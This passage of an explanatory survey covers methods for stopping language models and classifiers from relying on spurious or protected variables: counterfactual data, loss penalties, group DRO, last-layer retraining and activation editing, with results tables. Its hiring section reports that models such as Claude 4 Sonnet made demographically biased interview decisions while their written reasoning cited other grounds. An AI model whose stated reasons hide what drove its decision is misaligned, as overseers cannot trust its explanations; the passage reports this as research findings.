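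| Training | Sexism, hand-edited texts | Sexism, another source | Inference, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49% | 81% | 74% |
| With human edits | 92% | 83% | 72% |
| SALAD | 88% | 83% | 74% |

Training on counterfactual data produces huge gains on hand-edited texts but only about two points on texts from another source, so tests built from the same kind of edit greatly exaggerate the benefit. On natural language inference, training on human edits made results slightly worse, and training on language-model edits without the extra term made them worse still, at 69%. On sentiment, randomly replacing, inserting, deleting and moving words gave a better average than human edits, 91.5% against 90.7%, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from variety alone.

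The language model also edited less carefully than a person. In a review that began "Long, boring, blasphemous", a human editor kept "long" and changed the other two words. The model changed all three, which makes length seem like part of the reviewer's opinion of the film.

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows freer rewriting. A language model breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". The method then compares which words several classifiers rely on, treating words that most of them use as relevant to the label and words that only a few use as likely shortcuts. The language model rewrites triples that contain relevant words to fit a new label and keeps those that contain likely shortcuts. A program shuffles or drops some of the remaining triples, and the language model turns the result back into text.

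Training on these copies raised BERT's accuracy on the hand-edited film reviews from 52% to 87%, though an earlier automatic method reached 86%. Accuracy on MNLI, a large inference dataset, rose from 82% to 91%. CoBA also swaps gendered words. On a stereotype test where 50 is neutral, the score fell from 58.6 to 51.4. Because CoBA combines both procedures, the results don't show which one caused each gain, but the swap is the more likely cause of the lower stereotype score.

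One counterfactual copy changes a woman with a boyfriend into a man with a boyfriend, which also changes the person's apparent sexual orientation. Changing "boyfriend" to "girlfriend" would avoid that, but would also change the partner's sex. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reducing text to triples loses nuance and may introduce new spurious patterns.

### Replacing events with letters

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) randomizes the subject matter of logic puzzles, which shouldn't affect the answer. A language model replaces each event in a puzzle, such as husbands setting an alarm, with a placeholder, and a program fills the placeholders with random capital letters. The answer stays the same, so this is a thorough version of swapping. The method also converts new puzzles this way before giving them to the trained model,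 so it hides their subject matter too.

A model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned to reason step by step on PrOntoQA, a set of deduction puzzles. Some of the test puzzles contradicted common sense, and others used made-up words.

| Training data | Events | Ordinary puzzles | Against common sense | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 puzzles | Original | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| 100 puzzles | Letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
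| 90% of the data | Original | 100% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the data | Letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

The letters helped a great deal with puzzles that contradicted common sense, while more data of the original kind barely helped. Gui and Ji report that performance on ordinary puzzles fell by no more than 3%, but with 100 training puzzles it fell by 11 to 12 points. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, the letters helped with 100 examples but gave no clear advantage with 90% of the data.

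Replacing words with arbitrary symbols suits tasks where structure alone determines the answer. A lender couldn't judge an application in which "unpaid debts" had been replaced with the letter Q, because the decision depends on what the phrase means.

### How much does the balance matter?

All these methods make a shortcut less predictive in training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted artifacts in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't test augmentation, but their results suggest how much making a shortcut less predictive could achieve when a model writes answers instead of choosing labels.

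The table compares three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad. Each cell shows average accuracy, first with the artifact in 10% of the data, then with it in 90%.

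| Task and artifact in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Math: always between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a passage: contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a passage: always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

The word and date artifacts made almost no difference, probably because an answer can contain an unnecessary date and still be correct. The last artifact did great damage under SFT because it conflicts directly with answering the question.

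Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in math and that SFT is better for questions about a passage. The gaps between methods only weakly support this conclusion, because most of them already appear at 10% and the study had no version without artifacts. SFT also used three passes through the data and larger steps, while the other methods used one pass. DPO's losses may be small because it changed the models less.

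The kind of artifact in training data seems to matter more than how common it is. Removing superfluous dates would have helped little here. Swapping words in the questions wouldn't help either when nearly every good answer is "no answer", because the data contain too few real answers to learn from.

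## How can the training objective be made to penalize reliance on the variable?

Balanced data discourage a model from using a variable only indirectly, by making the variable useless for prediction. Developers can also penalize the reliance itself by adding a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × dependence.

Here "dependence" is some measure of how much the model's outputs vary with the variable, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. Alternatively, the developer can set a limit on dependence and minimize the prediction loss among models that stay below it. Training programs often enforce such a limit by adjusting the penalty weight λ during training. They raise λ while dependence is above the limit and lower it, though never below zero, while dependence is below the limit.

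The restaurant reviews illustrate the tradeoff that λ controls. The adjectives match the label in 80% of those reviews and the mention of pizza matches it in 90%, but on the new site pizza matches the label only 10% of the time. Suppose the penalty is the average change in the model's log-odds when an editor adds or removes the mention of pizza in a review. The table gives the best model for several values of λ, with the loss in natural logarithms.

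| λ | Log-odds from adjectives | Log-odds from pizza | Accuracy, original site | Accuracy, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.42 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.13 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

When λ is above 0.05, the adjectives determine the prediction whenever the two features conflict, which may be enough for a spurious feature. If the variable were an applicant's group, the developer would need a λ of at least 0.128, which removes the variable's influence completely.

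### Penalizing differences within a pair

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced this kind of penalty for text under the name counterfactual logit pairing. If g(x) is the model's log-odds for an input and x′ is a counterfactual version of it, the objective is

Σ prediction loss(x) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Their task was to detect toxic comments. An ordinary model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They trained small networks on Wikipedia comments, made pairs of comments by swapping 35 identity terms, and held out another 12 terms for testing. The table shows the average change in predicted probability after a swap in non-toxic comments.

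| Training | Terms swapped in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Identity terms hidden | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing did far better than augmentation on the terms used in training, and overall performance hardly changed. Augmentation trains the model only to label each copy correctly, so once both labels are right, it does little to bring the copies' scores together. Logit pairing penalizes any difference between the scores, so training continues to reduce the difference even when both labels are right.

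The method needs a list of words to swap but no information about who wrote the comments. It mostly taught the model to treat the listed words as interchangeable. The model's internal representations of these words had an average similarity of 0.87 instead of 0.25, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. The method helped only a little with words outside the list.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the model's answer. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" isn't. With the penalty's weight λ set to 5, the model misclassified 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught, and 27 of these had this kind of asymmetry. It caught only 20 toxic comments that the ordinary model had missed. Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty to non-toxic comments alone, but the identity terms' representations converged anyway, so the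 model treated the terms alike in toxic comments too.

### Penalizing dependence without pairs

When nobody can write convincing pairs, a developer can compare the model's predictions for whole groups. Veitch and colleagues use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be predictions for members of one group, b and b′ predictions for members of another, and k a similarity score that is near 1 for close predictions and near 0 for distant ones. Then

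MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

If the model's predictions have the same distribution for both groups, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero. Computing the penalty requires each training example to be labeled with the variable or a proxy for it.

Adversarial training has the same purpose and needs the same records. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the variable from the main model's outputs or internal representations. The main model then minimizes

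prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss,

so it gains by making the adversary fail. A common implementation reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the main model.

Adversarial training can stop helping when the correlation is strong. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) tests it on medical images, with the patient's age as the variable to ignore. The measure of age dependence rose from 21.7% with no added age shift to 32.2% with the largest shift, when the correlation was strongest. The higher figure is about the same as the average for ordinary training.

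### Which kind of independence?

A penalty that compares predictions across groups can enforce demographic parity if it compares all predictions, or equalized odds if it compares only predictions for examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues prove that the right choice depends on how the data were generated. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the variable Z does not affect, and how that part relates to Z in the data depends on how the data were generated.

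Suppose first that the label causes the text. A viewer decides how many stars a film deserves and then writes a review, and Z is the film's genre. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do, so genre and rating are correlated. The part of the review that genre doesn't affect still reflects the rating, so it correlates with genre too, but only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, that correlation disappears. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies equalized odds:

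f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

In other cases the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Suppose the correlation between sentiment and votes comes from confounding, because people who buy books are both more cheerful and freer with their votes. In this causal model, the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect has no link to sentiment at all, so an invariant predictor satisfies demographic parity:

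f(X) ⊥ Z.

If the correlation instead comes from how the examples were selected, the condition is again equalized odds, but only if the association is "purely spurious". This means that the rest of the text gives no further information about the label once Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect are known.

For demographic parity, the penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. For equalized odds, the MMD between these groups is computed separately for each of the two labels, and the penalty is the sum.

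A mismatched penalty can teach a model to rely on the variable it was meant to ignore. Suppose 70% of romantic comedy reviews are favorable and 30% of horror reviews are. A classifier that labels every review correctly satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. A penalty for violating demographic parity would push it either to make its scores less informative or to score horror reviews more favorably, which requires detecting the genre.

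Veitch and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In one experiment, the text caused the label, which was whether readers found the review helpful. In another, the label caused the text, because the label was whether the product was tagged "Clothing". In both, the model was supposed to ignore sentiment, which they tested by swapping favorable and unfavorable adjectives. The penalty that matched the task's causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the "Clothing" task, the demographic-parity penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were under ordinary training.

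They also planted an artificial feature by altering common words such as "the". The matching penalty cut the share of predictions that flipped when this feature changed to 1.4%. The other penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty seriously reduced accuracy.

The matching penalty also helped when the correlation changed. In training, the label agreed with sentiment in 30% of reviews. When it agreed in 80%, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty stayed much more accurate, though they lost some accuracy on data like the training data. On MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the equalized-odds penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, but the other penalty didn't help. Too strong a penalty made the model useless because it gave the same answer to every input, which is perfectly invariant.

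A theorem supports this robustness. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor that does best in training is also the best invariant predictor in any setting where only the non-causal link between Y and Z has changed. But it may not be the best predictor overall. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, but an invariant predictor can't use that detail even if it is informative everywhere. Accepting that loss makes sense only for an excluded variable.

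### Independent but not invariant

Passing either test does not prove that a model is counterfactually invariant. Imagine a lender whose model approves women with odd house numbers and men with even ones. If house numbers are unrelated to sex or repayment, half of each group gets a loan, and both penalties are zero. Yet changing any applicant's sex would reverse the model's decision about them.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this problem is general, because no set of independence conditions puts any lower bound on how often a yes-or-no prediction would stay the same if Z changed. A model that fails the right condition isn't invariant, but one that meets it may still change its predictions in individual cases when Z changes. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard it as unavoidable without counterfactual data. Their experiments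 suggest that ordinary training rarely produces a rule as perverse as the house-number rule, but a developer should still run paired tests afterward.

Fawkes and Evans also show that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those that don't use anything Z affects. If an applicant's sex has influenced everything on a résumé, the only such predictor gives every applicant the same score. Because full counterfactual fairness may therefore leave an employer unable to distinguish between applicants, it makes sense to decide which effects of the variable matter before choosing a penalty.

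### Limits on totals

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, put a limit on a model's outputs as a whole. Their models labeled what people in photos were doing and who was doing it. Men did the cooking in 33% of the cooking photos in the training data but in only 16% of the model's predictions. For each activity, they required

b − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b + γ,

where b is the men's share in the training data and γ is a margin of 0.05. The program labels all the photos, counts the men and women for each activity, and adjusts the scores wherever a limit is broken. It then labels the photos again, for up to 100 rounds. This is the moving penalty described above, but Zhao and colleagues applied it when the model made predictions, without retraining it.

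Across two tasks, the method reduced the exaggeration of gender ratios by 40.5% and 47.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the men's share rose to 20%, short of the 28% that the limit required. The target was the ratio in the training data, so the method does not correct any imbalance already in those data. It also requires a whole batch of predictions at once and outputs that state the person's gender.

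Other methods build a hard limit into training. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer that replaces a batch of predictions with the closest set in which two groups' averages differ by at most 0.05. In its experiments, the layer gave more accurate predictions than the moving penalty.

Such a guarantee concerns averages, and the layer can meet it by using the variable. If two groups of equal size average 0.60 and 0.50, the closest permitted predictions subtract 0.025 from everyone in the first group and add 0.025 to everyone in the second (unless some predictions reach their upper or lower limits). Two applicants who differ only in group then get different adjustments. This suits an owner who wants the groups to have similar averages, but not one who wants the model to ignore the group.

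### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) has no explicit measure of dependence. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g).

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form a group from each combination of label and shortcut, such as contradictions without a negation word, and minimize the largest group loss. In the restaurant example, this objective removes all reliance on pizza. Any positive weight on pizza lowers the loss for reviews that follow the pattern and raises it for the exceptions, and a negative weight does the opposite, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when the weight is zero.

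This objective can fail when a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI until it fitted nearly all the training data, its accuracy on the worst group in new data was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training. When they stopped training early, the figures were 77.7% and 66.0%. Average accuracy was about a point lower with group DRO.

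Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. A program can find negation words in 206,175 sentence pairs, but people would have to read each text to label many other variables. Two later methods need far fewer group labels.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own mistakes to find the exceptions:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
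3. Train a new model on data in which those examples appear many times.

The early model tends to rely on the shortcut, so its mistakes include the examples where the shortcut fails. On CivilComments, the worst-performing group made up 0.9% of the training data but 7.8% of the model's mistakes.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% with the backgrounds removed. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces that layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

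Kirichenko and colleagues compare the methods' accuracy on the worst group:

| Method | Where it needs group labels | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Validation set, to choose settings and train the last layer | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 77.7% | 69.9% |

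Just Train Twice needs a few group labels to choose its settings. With them, its worst-group accuracy on the bird photos was 86.7%, but this fell to 62.5%, below ordinary training, when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. A validation set of 119 photos worked as well as the full one.

A score near 70% on CivilComments doesn't show that a model ignores demographic terms. Liu and colleagues mention that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO, so much of the gain may come from correcting the rarity of toxic comments. DFR leaves the shortcut's representation in the network. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible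 to spurious correlations.

### Finding the variable

All these methods depend on someone knowing which variable to penalize, if only to label a validation set. *UNMASK* automates this step for text classifiers, using shortcuts written as rules that a program can run:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes rules, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.
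2. A program keeps the rules that correlate with a label, and checks each correlation again on data it had set aside.
3. A language model edits texts so that a rule no longer applies but the meaning stays the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier relies on that shortcut.
4. The program uses the confirmed rules to sort the training data into groups, and DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced sample.

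On CivilComments, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% with ordinary training to 71.8% for BERT, and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining. It used no demographic labels, yet it matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human labels. BERT still reached 68.2% when the groups were based on single-word statistics instead, so the language model's rules account for only part of the gain.

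The editing step shows whether a model uses a correlation, whereas statistical tests such as the one by Gardner and colleagues show only that the correlation exists. One pattern in MNLI, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of the associated label tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six.

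The rules for CivilComments covered only six of the eight demographic categories and missed mentions of men and women. A developer who needs a filter to ignore gender would still have to name gender. Discovery therefore suits spurious correlations better than excluded variables, which the developer usually knows and lacks only labels for. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces those labels with people's descriptions of themselves, but it erases the information from the model's activations instead of penalizing its use.

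### Which methods still compete?

Most of these methods are several years old, but researchers in 2026 still use group DRO, Just Train Twice and DFR as baselines. No method is best on every dataset. In the *UNMASK* experiments, DFR was best on CivilComments but did no better than ordinary training on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words mislead a model about whether one sentence follows from the other. The best method on HANS was a product of experts, in which a small model predicts the label from the shortcuts alone and the main model learns mainly from what the small one gets wrong. With extra weight on rare combinations, it raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Just Train Twice couldn't be compared on CivilComments because the ordinary model made too few mistakes to learn from.

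Better pretraining reduced reliance on word overlap but not on mentions of minorities. With ordinary training, RoBERTa reached 74.5% on HANS, far above BERT, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower than BERT's. This may be because mentions of minorities do correlate with toxicity in much of the text these models are trained on.

Results on images give more reason for caution. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), ordinary training reached 83.8% on the worst group in a set of celebrity photos, and group DRO, DFR and an adversarial method all came within 0.3 points of that. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed how examples in the smallest groups looked between training and testing, and a version of DFR then reached only 50.3% on the worst group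 in celebrity photos. Balancing the sample helps little if its few examples that break the correlation don't resemble those the model will meet.

Wrong labels are another hazard. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that the standard set of bird photos contains some. Methods such as Just Train Twice, which repeat the examples a model gets wrong, will repeat mislabeled examples along with the real exceptions.

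Nearly all this evidence comes from small classifiers, so it is a better guide to building a toxicity filter than to training a chatbot. A model that writes free text has no single label or score to equalize. Recent work applies the penalty to the rewards used in training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* equalizes the expected reward across paired prompts. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead constrains the reward model to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds or a counterfactual condition.

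## Can the variable be removed from the model's internal activations?

Developers can also edit a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without changing its parameters. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 18 layers. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Concept erasure changes these vectors so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict a chosen variable from them.

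Removing a variable from the activations is practical only if the model stores it in a simple way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. If u is a vector of length 1 in the direction for "woman" and v is an activation, the dot product v·u measures how strongly v expresses that concept. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) describes a complication called superposition. Models can store more concepts than their activations have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so editing one concept can disturb others.

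Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from erasing a concept from a model and measuring the effect on its predictions. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, removed linearly readable information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The prediction error of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the directions for parts of speech. The size of the effect is harder to trust, because the edit probably damaged more than grammar. After it, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a program that uses only the frequency of each token.

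### Making the group averages equal

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an early erasure method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable, such as gender, from the vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the classifier uses. If w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, each vector x becomes x − (x·w)w, and the classifier gives every input the same score.
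3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

They tried this on GloVe, an older set of vectors that represent single words. A linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced accuracy only to 80.7%, so the vectors encode gender in ways people don't think to look for. But after 35 rounds, a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

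Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and disturbed the other vectors less.

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean. If the means are equal, the classifier's average score is therefore the same in every group, and under a convex loss such as cross-entropy it can do no better than a constant. If the means differ, a classifier can use the difference between them to beat a constant guess.

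The LEACE method makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. P picks out the directions that correlate with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula removes only one direction.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using BERT's vectors to predict each person's profession. LEACE reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their true profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

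### When the variable is related to the task

The gap can return because LEACE equalizes the mean activations for all men and all women, but not those for male nurses and female nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the variable is associated with the label, an eraser that equalizes the means both overall and within each label leaves a linear classifier no information about the label.

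The reason is short. Suppose that erasure has made men and women equal within each profession, with mean vectors m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons. If a share π₁ of the women and π₀ of the men are nurses, the overall means for women and men differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if nursing is equally common in both groups or the vectors no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons on average. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, equalizing the overall means either destroys the linear signal for profession or leaves gender readable within a profession. Like the choice between demographic parity and equalized odds, this choice depends on whether the label should be allowed to explain a difference between groups.

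He and colleagues tested this on image vectors, including some from chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the variable to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A version that equalizes the means within each diagnosis recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost, though it leaked about as much within diagnoses. It requires examples labeled with both the diagnosis and the variable.

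### Moving activations to the midpoint

These methods suit a system that summarizes a text in one vector and passes it to a classifier. A chatbot has vectors for every token at every layer, and nobody has labeled each token with a race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, therefore used affine concept editing, a method from earlier research on why models refuse requests:

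1. Run the model on prompts that signal each group, and average its activations at each layer to get the group means r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, then divide each number in the result by that number's standard deviation.
3. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
4. Find the midpoint of the two groups' projections, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
5. When the model reads a new prompt, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

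In two dimensions, suppose u = (1, 0) and the groups' means project to 5 and 1, so b is 3. An activation of (5, 2) becomes (5, 2) − (5 − 3)(1, 0) = (3, 2). An activation of (1, 2) from the other group also becomes (3, 2), so the model can no longer distinguish the two candidates at this point. The second number, which might represent work experience, is unchanged.

Zeroing the direction would also make the two candidates identical, at (0, 2). But zero is outside the range between the groups' values, so later layers would receive values unlike those they usually get. In early trials, zeroing damaged Google's Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

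The division in step 2 helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' general abilities, but it can tilt u away from the line between the group means. When it does, the edit brings the means closer together without making them equal, so it lacks LEACE's guarantee and its success has to be measured.

### The hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks first checked how well instructions worked. They took real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, one of which also ruled out favoring historically disadvantaged groups. In simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between demographic groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

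The warnings stopped working when the prompt contained details that a real employer might include. Adding Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture raised Mistral Small's racial gap from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored black and female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

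Newer models seem to be biased in the same direction. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on hiring choices, and all six leaned toward marginalized groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, though, being listed first had a much larger effect (0.80) than demographics (0.11).

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review it. This included the reasoning about 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's demographics changed. In one pair, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that skills from government work would transfer to a technology company, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

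They then edited the activations of four open models along the race and gender directions together, at every layer and token. They had computed these directions from the synthetic questions by Tamkin and colleagues, not from résumés. Even so, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

The edits also worked when only a college suggested the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edits removed most of this preference. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college, since the edits used directions learned from other cues. Editing activations therefore has an advantage over deleting names, but it depends on the model representing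 race. A model that had only learned to subtract points for a college, like the linear model in the earlier hiring example, would have no direction for race to edit.

The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The acceptance rates come from the prompts with company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
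| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias seems unlikely to be the main reason Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Even if the model's race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the best-treated group would have added only about 12 points. The edit probably also made the model less strict, much as the instructions in Christian and Mazor's experiments made models answer "yes" more often. An employer could check this by comparing the edited and original models' decisions on anonymous résumés.

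### An edit that generalized poorly

The success across different prompts is surprising given an earlier study. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B and a small Llama model to assess invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. Instructions did badly here too. Gemma's bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and stronger wording made it reject everyone.

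Nguyen and Tan's edit used 500 directions instead of one. They searched for directions along which copying one applicant's values into another applicant's activations would change the decision just as swapping the names would. At the best layers, Gemma's decisions after this copying matched the swapped-name decisions about 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values along these directions with the average over all races.

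The bias score in the table is 0 if every applicant gets the same decision under all four races, and 50 if applicants always get in under two of the races and never under the other two.

| Where the edit came from, and where it was used | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same task | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5 points |
| Hiring, same task | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2 points |
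| Admissions, used on hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

For Gemma, the edit from admissions also worked in hiring. But when the same facts appeared as a list, it made Gemma reject nearly everyone, which lowers the bias score without making the model fairer. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire vector worked about as well as editing the 500 directions, so targeting those directions added little. For Llama, the edits failed in hiring and in all the new settings.

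Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. They edited one direction per variable, while Nguyen and Tan edited about a quarter of Gemma's dimensions. Removing 500 random directions was often enough to make Gemma reject everyone. Karvonen and Marks also averaged over varied prompts, edited every layer instead of one, and used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion. Without a study that changes these one at a time, an employer should retest an edit whenever the prompt changes.

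### Adding a vector instead

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to make a concept stronger or weaker. It is useful for testing whether a direction affects decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering along a direction for expertise changed how often models hired candidates. The internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates didn't differ significantly, so an internal difference doesn't prove that a decision is biased.

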